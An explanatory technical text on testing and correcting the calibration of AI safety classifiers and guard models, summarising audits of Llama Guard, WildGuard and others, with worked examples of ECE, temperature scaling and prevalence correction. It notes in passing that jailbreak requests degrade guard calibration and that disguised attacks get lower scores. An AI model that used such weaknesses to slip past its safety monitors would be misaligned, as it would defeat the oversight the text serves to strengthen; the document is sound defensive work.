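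An operator who needs a low false-positive rate can test a candidate classifier before choosing it by scoring 10,000 harmless requests from the service's own traffic and sorting the scores. For a rate of 1%, the threshold has to separate the top 100 requests from the rest. If 400 requests share the highest score, no threshold can do that, and the operator would have to accept a rate of 4% or flag nothing. The test should use log-odds where they are available, because rounding probabilities can create ties.

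## Testing whether the scores are calibrated

A classifier with finely graded scores can still give 0.95 to a group of requests of which only 70% are harmful. The operator can't detect this from the scores alone and has to compare them with labels.

### From labelled requests to a reliability diagram

1. **Sample by score.** If 0.1% of requests are harmful, 1,000 requests picked at random will contain about one harmful request. It is better to divide a day's traffic into score ranges and pick requests at random within each range, taking a larger share from the high ranges. The harmful share within each range is then still a fair estimate. The sample should include no requests from the classifier's training data.

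2. **Label the sample.** The labellers need the written target and shouldn't see the scores.

3. **Sort the requests into bins.** Bins can have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or contain equal numbers of requests. On live traffic, equal-width bins may leave nearly everything in the lowest bin. One boundary should lie at the threshold, so that no bin mixes flagged and passed requests.

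4. **Plot each bin.** A reliability diagram has the bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its requests that are harmful on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the scores are too high, and a point above it means that they are too low.

Suppose an operator does this for 1,000 requests, and for simplicity the classifier gives each of them either 0.95 or 0.05.

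| Score | Requests | Harmful | Harmful share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 25 points too high |
| 0.05 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 3 points too high |

The diagram has two points, both below the diagonal. Real diagrams usually have ten or fifteen points, but a guard like the one Na tested, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, would produce little more than two.

A bin with few requests gives an unreliable point. If the true harmful share is 70%, a sample of 100 requests will usually have a harmful share between 61% and 79%. The 25-point gap in the example is therefore real, but a 5-point gap could be chance.

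### ECE, Brier score and log loss

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (requests in bin / all requests) × |harmful share − average score|

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.052. This average of about five points is much smaller than the gap among the requests the system acts on. With a threshold of 0.5, the system acts only on requests that score 0.95, and their precision is 70%, not 95%. The flagged bin holds a tenth of the requests, so only a tenth of its gap enters the average. If the system flagged 1% of traffic, the same gap would add 0.0025. An operator should therefore report the gap among flagged requests separately.

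ECE can also be perfect when the scores are useless. In the example, 88 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, so a program that gave every request a score of 0.088 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores couldn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The Brier score and log loss compare each score p with its own label y, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. For n requests:

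Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (p − y)²

log loss = −(1/n) × sum of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, uses the natural logarithm here. Lower values are better for both. The next table shows all three measures for the example's scores, a corrected version of those scores, and the constant.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05, as above | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.193 |
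| Corrected to 0.70 and 0.02 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| 0.088 for every request | 0 | 0.080 | 0.298 |

The constant score does as well as the corrected scores on ECE and better than the original ones. It does worst on the other two measures because they also depend on how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A poor Brier score can therefore come from poor calibration or poor separation, so an operator also needs the diagram to tell which. A single harmful request with a score of exactly zero makes log loss infinite, so programs replace zero with a tiny number. For a guard with many extreme scores, the log loss then depends on which number they use.

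Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found that scores with a lower ECE can be worse at separating unsafe inputs from safe ones. They asked seven models that read both text and images to classify inputs as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the instruction, and averaged the 15 scores. The averaged scores had some ability to rank inputs, with an AUC of 0.731. A constant score of 0.403, the unsafe share in one dataset's training examples, cannot rank inputs at all, yet it had a lower average ECE on both test sets.

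Small samples also inflate ECE. It uses the absolute value of each gap, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If the true harmful share is 50% and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the gap in a bin of 20 requests will still average 9 points.

### Confidence in the verdict and probability of harm

Most papers on guard models compute a different ECE from the one above. They start from the model's confidence in its own verdict, which is the larger of p and 1 − p, and compare it with accuracy:

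ECE of the verdict = sum over bins of (requests in bin / all requests) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A score of 0.05 means 95% confidence in "safe", so all 1,000 requests in the example have a confidence of 0.95 and fall into one bin. The classifier is right about 70 of the 100 requests it flags and 882 of the 900 it passes, so its accuracy is 95.2% and the calibration error is 0.002. It is overconfident by 25 points on the requests it flags and underconfident by 3 points on those it passes, but the two almost cancel because nine times as many requests pass.

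The same scores therefore have an error of 0.2 points by the usual measure, 5.2 points for the probability of harm, and 25 points among the requests on which the system acts. Setting a threshold on the probability of harm requires the second measure or, preferably, the third. If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, the usual measure is never larger than the second. A high published ECE then means that the probability of harm is poorly calibrated too, but a low one is little evidence that the scores of flagged requests are accurate.

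Liu and colleagues and Hu both use the verdict version. Weng and colleagues use the probability of harm.

### The first broad audit of guard models

Liu and colleagues published their audit in October 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested nine open guard models on twelve public test sets: seven of requests, four of answers and one of jailbreak attempts. All nine guards can judge answers, and six can also judge requests. They left out hosted moderation services, whose scores they didn't consider simple probabilities.

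Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor calibration in their conference slides, and every guard's average was above that. WildGuard had the lowest average on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge, a guard from Shanghai AI Lab, had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% for both tasks. Scores clustered near the extremes, and on one set of requests Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

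The ranking of the guards is less certain than the general finding. Two of the seven request sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a program that gave every request a score of 0.99 would look almost perfectly calibrated on them. Averaging the published results for only the other five sets changes the ranking.

| Guard | Average ECE, all seven request sets | Average ECE, five mixed sets |
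|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |

Llama Guard's poor average comes largely from HarmBench, where its ECE was 68.1%, presumably because it confidently labelled most of the harmful requests safe. This is a serious failure, but mainly one of recall. On the mixed sets, Llama Guard is about as well calibrated as its successors, and the best-calibrated guard there is one of NVIDIA's two Aegis models.

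Calibration was worse on requests that contained jailbreaks. The six guards had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3% on these requests, while the nine guards had ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8% on the answers to them. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the requests and an F1 of 92.8%, so even a guard whose verdicts are mostly correct can be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks change the wording of requests more than that of answers, which would make the answers look more like the guards' training data.

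The results for answers also depended on which model wrote them. Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar, another open model. Meta trained Llama Guard on answers from its own Llama models, which may explain the difference. But WildGuard was trained on answers from several models, and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Each of these comparisons uses only 33 to 69 answers, so few that even a perfectly calibrated guard could easily show an ECE of 10%. The largest differences are too big to be due to chance, so an operator who replaces the main model should repeat the calibration test for any guard that reads its answers.

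Published ECE values for the same guard and test set also differ between studies. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 7.7% for Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, while Liu and colleagues measured 13.9%. For WildGuard on ToxicChat, they measured 8.0% and 19.8% respectively. Differences in the guard's template, the software or the version of the test set could explain the gaps. An operator should treat a published ECE as a reason to test the guard in the exact set-up that will go into service.

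### One-word requests and blank answers

To look for causes, Liu and colleagues gave the guards inputs with almost no content. In the first test, the whole request was either a single space or the word "unsafe". Neither contains a question or instruction, so a guard should classify both as safe.

| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a space | Probability of "safe" for the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
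| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that one word can make many guards confidently predict harm. The table supports this for Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive. But Aegis-Guard-Defensive leaned towards "unsafe" even when given only a space, and WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 still gave the right verdict.

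Lek and colleagues saw similar behaviour on more realistic requests. They revealed each XSTest prompt to several guards a tenth at a time. Scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, and moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse the verdict. Such jumps would help explain why so many scores end up near zero or one.

In the second test, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced every answer with a space, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge the answer. Although a blank answer can't harm anyone, the guards' scores depended partly on the request. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after safe requests, but after unsafe requests it fell to 29.0% for Llama Guard, 21.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.4% for Llama Guard 3.

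A later test by Lek and colleagues is more convincing, because a blank answer is an odd input. They paired each of 250 safe answers with both a safe request and an unsafe one. The share of answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe requests. The difference was 31 points for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3, but close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for requests and answers. An operator who multiplies or adds a request score and an answer score from the same guard may therefore count the request twice.

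### Safety-Flag and the direction of errors

The audit covered only dedicated guards. Hu's benchmark Safety-Flag tests six general-purpose models and four guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven datasets, and converts every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The items include requests, answers, dialogues, statements about groups of people and descriptions of everyday actions.

Two language models relabelled 150 of the items to check the conversion. They agreed closely with the converted labels overall (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87) but less on the items from the Aegis dataset (0.68 and 0.61), so some apparent errors on those items may be errors in the labels.

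The general-purpose models had to choose between option A (flag the item) and option B (let it pass). Hu computed the confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. The class-specific columns give the ECE of the verdict separately for harmful and benign items.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
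| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 1.53 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% | 1.42 |

Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran only once and with mixed numerical precision. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE but is still a poor moderator, missing more than half of the harmful items. Both can be true because ECE compares a model's confidence with its overall accuracy. OLMo's verdicts are right 68% of the time, and its ECE of 12.7% implies an average confidence of about 80%. Llama-3.1-8B is right 54% of the time, with a higher average confidence of about 90%.

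OLMo's lead is also smaller than it looks, because all six models did worse than a constant score of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.693 whatever the labels are. In Weng and colleagues' tests of models that read images, the wording with the median log loss also did worse than a constant 0.5 in all 14 combinations of model and test set. Raw scores from general-purpose models can therefore be worse than no information if an operator reads them as probabilities, even when they rank items fairly well.

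When Hu asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, the ECE was lower for every model, from 4.0% for OLMo to 18.9% for Llama. ProbGuard also found that stated numbers can have smaller errors than token probabilities.

The class-specific columns show the direction of each model's errors. Llama flags nearly all items, so its ECE is 3.0% on harmful ones and 73.0% on benign ones. OLMo has the opposite pattern. But a high value in these columns doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. In the earlier example, the scores are perfectly calibrated after correction to 0.70 and 0.02, but the ECE on harmful requests alone is 0.44. Of the 88 harmful requests, 70 have a correct verdict with 70% confidence, a gap of 0.30, and 18 have a wrong verdict with 98% confidence, a gap of 0.98. The ECE is high because it is conditioned on the true label, which an operator doesn't know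 when a request arrives.

The error rates also depend on which letter means "flag". Hu swapped the letters for four of the models on three datasets, so that B meant "flag" instead of A. On XSTest, Llama then flagged 33% of benign items instead of 97%. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, but the share of benign items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Hu attributes reversals like OLMo's to a preference for one answer position. Llama still leaned towards overflagging, but the 64-point fall suggests that much of its overflagging came from a preference for the letter A. Anyone who builds a score from such a question should run it with both letter assignments and compare the results.

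### How the guards compared

Hu left the moral judgments out of the comparison with dedicated guards because those guards weren't designed for that task. The table gives averages over the other six datasets.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
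| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |

All four guards flag fewer benign items and have a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model. But Aegis and WildGuard, which have the best values, were each trained on data that overlaps with the dataset of the same name. Without the results affected by this overlap, the guards' average ECE is 13%, still clearly below the general-purpose models' average of 20.5%.

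Llama-3.1-8B also raises the general-purpose average. Qwen2.5-32B averages 13.8% in Hu's results over the same six datasets, better than Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Dedicated guards therefore don't always do better, although Qwen2.5-32B is several times their size and would cost more to run on every request.

ShieldGemma misses harmful items because its policy covers only four types of harm, and the test includes many others. An operator with a narrow policy might not mind, but for one who wants broad coverage, half of the harmful items would get through.

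### Beyond balanced tests in English

Half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, and calibration depends on that share. In the 1,000-request example, 80% of the harmful requests and 3.3% of the harmless ones score 0.95. In the next table, those two rates stay the same and only the share of harmful requests changes.

| Share of all requests that are harmful | Share of requests scoring 0.95 that are harmful |
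|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 8.8%, as in the example | 70% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |

A classifier's score of 0.95 that looks almost exactly right on a balanced test would be wrong by more than 90 percentage points on traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful. The rates at which the classifier flags harmful and harmless items are more likely to stay the same, provided that the test items resemble the traffic.

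Calibration results from Safety-Flag may not hold for other languages or long conversations, because it is in English and uses single exchanges. Hu lists both as limits. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for Hindi that translating a request can change a guard's verdict. In a long conversation, the harmful part may be spread over several messages that each look harmless, which a test of single exchanges can't detect.

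Calibration also depends on the format of the input. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on inputs that come with their own safety policy. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these test sets. The researchers then retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a conversation and an agent's log. Its average ECE fell by 35 points on the unfamiliar formats and changed by only 0.04 points on ordinary requests and answers.

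The original and retrained guards would thus look equally well calibrated on the usual tests, although the retrained one is far better on agent logs. Pham and colleagues were testing their own method, and its training data were largely synthetic, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real logs. An operator whose model browses the web or runs code still needs labelled examples of those sessions, because a good result on chat messages doesn't show that the scores are calibrated for them.

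## Correcting the scores

If a classifier's scores are too high or too low, an operator can often correct them without retraining the classifier. A formula turns each raw score into a new one that should be closer to the observed share of harmful requests.

All but one of the formulas in this table start from g, the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, which equals the log-odds of the raw score. L is the logistic function, L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability.

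| Correction | New score | Data needed | Order of the scores | Decisions at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L(g / T) | Labelled requests | Same | Same |
| Platt scaling | L(a × g + b) | Labelled requests | Same if a is positive | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of the raw score | More labelled requests | No reversals, but new ties | Can change |
| Contextual calibration | L(g − gap for an empty input) | One empty input | Same | Can change |
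| Batch calibration | L(g − gap of the average scores in a batch) | Unlabelled requests | Same within a batch | Can change |
| Prevalence correction | L(g + log of new prior odds / old prior odds) | Old and new prevalence | Same | Can change |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every gap by one positive number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. With T = 5:

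| Raw score | Gap | Gap / 5 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −0.92 | 0.29 |

The engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled requests that the classifier didn't see in training. This takes a fraction of a second, according to Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method for calibration in 2017. They suggest that modern networks tend to need a temperature above 1 because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the log loss only by making the network more confident.

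The order of the scores stays the same, and so does every decision at a threshold of 0.5. Decisions at any other threshold change unless the operator adjusts the threshold too. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the system stops flagging the request with the raw score of 0.99, because its new score is 0.71. A request now needs a raw score of about 0.99998 to reach 0.9.

The operator can avoid this by applying the same formula to the old threshold. The threshold then moves from 0.9 to 0.61, and the system flags the same requests as before. The operator can instead set a new threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is, which makes sense once the scores can be used as probabilities.

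Temperature scaling can also make a guard look safer than it is. Lek and colleagues count wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90% as overconfident errors. A temperature of 5 would remove nearly all of these from the count, but the verdicts would still be wrong.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A single temperature can't correct scores that are too high on both sides of 0.5. In the earlier example, 70% of the 100 requests that scored 0.95 were harmful, and so were 2% of the 900 that scored 0.05. The verdicts were right 95.2% of the time, so the best temperature is 0.99, which changes the scores only to 0.952 and 0.048.

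Platt scaling can correct both, because its second number, b, moves all the gaps in the same direction. With a = 0.80 and b = −1.52, the scores become 0.70 and 0.02, which match the harmful shares. However, this can change which requests a system flags. A request with a raw score of 0.80 would get a new score of 0.40, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag it.

Platt (1999) introduced the method in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier whose raw output isn't a probability. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives a version that avoids numerical problems, which engineers can follow when they write the fitting code.

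Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, finds the step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled requests among those that never fall as the raw score rises. It doesn't assume a particular curve. Suppose an engineer labels 50 requests at each of four scores, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and finds harmful shares of 10%, 40%, 20% and 70%. The second share is higher than the third, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their average, 30%. The new scores are 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70.

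Requests at 0.7 and 0.8 now have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The highest step can also be too extreme. If the 15 highest-scoring requests in the sample all happen to be harmful, later requests in that range will get a score of exactly 1.

Wikipedia's *Platt scaling* reports that isotonic regression works better than Platt scaling, particularly with plenty of data. In Guo and colleagues' tests on images and documents, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 16 of 19 cases. The only task with two labels, as there would be for safe and unsafe requests, was an exception, with a slightly lower ECE for isotonic regression (1.65% against 1.84%).

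Methods with many adjustable numbers did much worse in some of these tests. Matrix scaling lets every label's logit affect every other label's score, so a classifier with 30 harm categories would need 930 fitted numbers. On one image set with 100 labels, matrix scaling raised a network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while a single temperature lowered it to 1.3%. The likely reason, given in *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), is that calibration sets are usually too small to fit so many numbers.

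### Corrections that need no labels

A model's instructions may make it favour one label, whatever the request contains. Contextual calibration corrects for this. The engineer gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. For every later request, the system divides each label's probability by the recorded one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

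Aegis-Guard-Defensive gives an input of a single space a 70.6% probability of being unsafe, which looks like a real bias. Dividing it out lowers a raw score of 0.60 to 0.38. WildGuard gives the same input a probability of 0.5%, so the same calculation raises a raw score of 0.05 to 0.91. The method was designed for questions where an empty input should give both labels the same probability. For a guard model, the correct answer to an empty input is "safe", so the method corrects for a bias that WildGuard doesn't have here and moves nearly every score towards "unsafe".

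Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average probabilities over a batch of real requests. A request whose raw score equals the batch's average then gets a corrected score of 0.5. This correction is reasonable if about half of the batch is harmful. On ordinary traffic, the average raw score might be 0.02, and a request with a raw score of 0.10 would become 0.84. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.5 would flag every request with an above-average raw score.

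### Results on general-purpose models

Hu tested temperature scaling on the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. He pooled the roughly 1,400 items from seven datasets, fitted one temperature per model on a random half and measured ECE on the other half. The table shows averages over 20 such splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
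| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

The correction cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. All six temperatures were well above 1, which means the models had been overconfident. The correction didn't make any of them better at moderation, and Llama still flags 85% of benign items. But a raw score of 0.99 from Llama now becomes 0.62, which is closer to its accuracy of 54%.

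### Results on guard models

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections on dedicated guards. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it on all the other test sets, because most of those had no separate data for fitting. They used a space as the empty input for contextual calibration and each whole test set as the batch for batch calibration. The table shows average ECE over the seven sets of requests.

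| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |

Temperature scaling changed little. Contextual calibration had the lowest average calibration error for four of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for requests, except with WildGuard. Batch calibration made every guard worse. Its worst results were on the two sets that contain only harmful requests, where moving the average score to the middle is clearly wrong.

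Those two sets also make contextual calibration look better than it is. After the correction, WildGuard's ECE was 0.2% and 0.1% on them but 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, where most requests are safe. A guard that labels almost everything unsafe would produce this pattern. Llama Guard 2 and 3, which also confidently classify a space as "safe", show a milder version of the pattern.

When the two harmful-only sets and XSTest are left out of the averages, contextual calibration clearly helped only two guards. It lowered the average ECE of Llama Guard from 19.6% to 16.3% and that of Aegis-Guard-Defensive from 18.8% to 14.9%. It raised the average for Llama Guard 2 (22.8% to 24.1%), Llama Guard 3 (20.6% to 22.8%) and WildGuard (21.3% to 35.7%), and hardly changed the sixth. The two guards it helped were among the three least confident that an input containing only a space is safe. An operator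 can check the guard's score for that input first, and skip the method if the score is close to zero.

For answers, temperature scaling was more useful. It lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 points, but every guard's average was still above 14% after correction.

### Why temperature scaling worked in one study and not the other

Guo and colleagues state that all the methods they tested assume the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. Hu's random halves meet this assumption, but Liu and colleagues' tests do not, because the other sets, unlike XSTest, include real conversations and adversarial requests.

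Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. On XSTest, where each temperature was tested on the data used to fit it, the six guards' average ECE fell from 15.6% to about 11%. On the other six sets of requests, it didn't improve, going from 22.0% to 22.1%.

But even on XSTest the error fell only by a factor of 1.4, far less than in Hu's study, so the mismatch can't explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues' limit on the temperature probably doesn't explain the rest. They allowed values only up to 5, and five of Hu's six models needed more, but a temperature near 5 would have changed the guards' errors much more than the published results show.

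The two studies also corrected different kinds of model. Hu reports temperature scaling only for general-purpose models, while Liu and colleagues tested only guards. The guards' errors may be more one-sided, like those in the example that needed Platt scaling. Still, a single fitted number can improve a guard's scores, as it did for Na's ResponseGuard.

Some of the remaining difference may come from how ECE is calculated. Hu calculates one ECE for all seven datasets together, so scores that are too high on one dataset can cancel scores that are too low on another. Liu and colleagues calculate ECE for each dataset and then take the average. Before correction, Hu's pooled ECE for OLMo is 12.7%, while the average of Hu's ECEs for the separate datasets is 17.2%.

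An operator can test whether the temperature correction lasts for a particular guard by using two labelled samples of live traffic, for example from different months. The operator fits the temperature on half of the first sample, then measures ECE with and without the correction on the other half and on the second sample. The correction would not be lasting if it lowered ECE a lot on the first sample but not on the second.

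### One correction for many kinds of request

A single correction can be right on average but wrong for particular subjects. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) divided requests to LLaMA3-8B into clusters and applied one threshold that flagged 5% of safe requests overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe requests, the threshold flagged none of the safe requests in 71 clusters and more than half of them in 7.

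The paper's method fits a separate multiplier and constant for each cluster, using a small number of labels. A cluster with few labels could easily get extreme values by chance, so the method pulls each cluster's values towards those fitted on all the data. This correction can change the order of requests from different clusters, which none of the formulas in the table can do when the whole service uses one version.

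An operator may want to compare a request's score with the scores that harmless requests on the same subject usually get. If harmless questions about network security regularly score 0.8 and harmless questions about cooking score 0.01, a cooking question that scores 0.7 may deserve more attention than a security question that scores 0.8. The operator would need labeled requests from each subject to find out.

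Another option is to train the score on frequencies from the start. ProbGuard, for example, is trained on the share of a model's answers that are unsafe. Huang and colleagues report that its ECE on the PKU prompt set was 2.5%, 2.8% and 0.7% for the three models it was built to protect.

### Correcting for prevalence

Even a perfect correction on a balanced test set gives the wrong probabilities on live traffic. Temperature scaling can make them worse. If a million harmless requests each have a raw score of 0.01, their scores add up to 10,000 expected harmful requests. Scaling with a temperature of 5 raises each score to about 0.285 and the total to about 285,000.

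The correction for prevalence follows from Bayes' rule, with the score as the evidence. The odds of harm at a given score equal the prior odds (harmful to harmless requests overall) times the score's likelihood ratio. If only the prevalence changes, the likelihood ratio is the same on the test set and on live traffic. Dividing the equation for live traffic by the one for the test set removes it:

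new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a request has a score of 0.99, calibrated for a test set in which half of the requests are harmful. Its old odds are 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, and the old prior odds are 1. If one in 1,000 live requests is harmful, the new prior odds are 1/999. The new odds are 99/999, or 0.099, so the corrected probability is about 0.09.

| Calibrated score on a half-harmful test set | If 1 request in 100 is harmful | If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful |
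|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The order of the scores doesn't change, but a threshold left at 0.5 would now flag only requests that scored at least 0.999 on the old scale. As with temperature scaling, the operator has to convert the old threshold or choose a new one.

The formula works only on calibrated scores. If the 0.99 is a raw score that calibration would lower to 0.71, the final probability is 0.25%, not 9%. With Platt scaling, the engineer can calibrate the score and correct for the prior in one step by adding to b the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds.

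The standard reference is *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. They point out that a classifier's probabilities depend on the share of each class in its training data, and that an operator can adjust the probabilities for new shares without retraining the model.

### Estimating the new prevalence

The result depends heavily on the new prevalence. If two requests in 1,000 are harmful instead of one, the score of 0.99 becomes 17% instead of 9%. Operators rarely know this number, so Saerens and colleagues also give a way to estimate it from unlabelled data:

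1. Start with the prevalence of the old data.
2. Correct every new request's score for the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Use the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

Latinne and colleagues (2001) had earlier used the same method to label maps from remote-sensing data, and it increased the classification rate by 5.8%. Harmful requests, however, are rare compared with the large classes in maps.

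The service with a million requests a day shows the difficulty. Its system flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If the score has only two values, flagged and passed, the procedure arrives at this estimate:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The service flags 1.089% of its traffic, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate on live traffic is actually 1.1% but the operator still uses 1%, the service flags about 1.19% and the estimate more than doubles to 0.21%. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.9%, the estimate falls to zero. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate is therefore enough to make the estimate useless. Labelling a sample of live requests is slower but much safer.

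### When the assumption fails

The correction is valid only if harmful requests have the same distribution of scores on the test set as on live traffic, and harmless requests do too. Test sets for safety classifiers often don't meet this condition, because their developers include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to a service is harmful, and that on the test set 49.5% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones score about 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 99, and the corrected probability that a request with this score is harmful is 9%. If the service's ordinary harmless traffic is easier to classify and only 0.05% of it scores that high, the ratio is 990 and the true probability is 50%. If a security company then joins the service and the share of harmless requests that score that high rises to 2%, the ratio drops to about 25 and the probability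 to 2.4%, although the prevalence has not changed.

The harmful requests can change as well. If attackers learn to disguise their requests, those requests will get lower scores, so a low score will be weaker evidence that a request is harmless. A formula that adjusts only for prevalence doesn't correct for this.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial solution, which treats each class as a mixture of subclasses and assumes that only their shares change. Harmless traffic, for instance, might consist of cooking, homework and security questions, each with its own stable distribution of scores. When the security company joins, the share of security questions rises, and the correction can allow for that. The paper's tests used synthetic and remote-sensing data, so the method's value for safety classifiers is unknown. The method also wouldn't help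 with an attack that belongs to none of the existing subclasses.

### Fitting the correction on live traffic

An operator can avoid the prevalence correction by fitting Platt scaling or isotonic regression directly on labelled live requests. If high-scoring requests make up a larger share of the sample than of the traffic, the operator has to weight each labelled request by the number of requests it represents. If people labelled 500 of the 5,000 requests in a score range, each of those 500 has a weight of ten.

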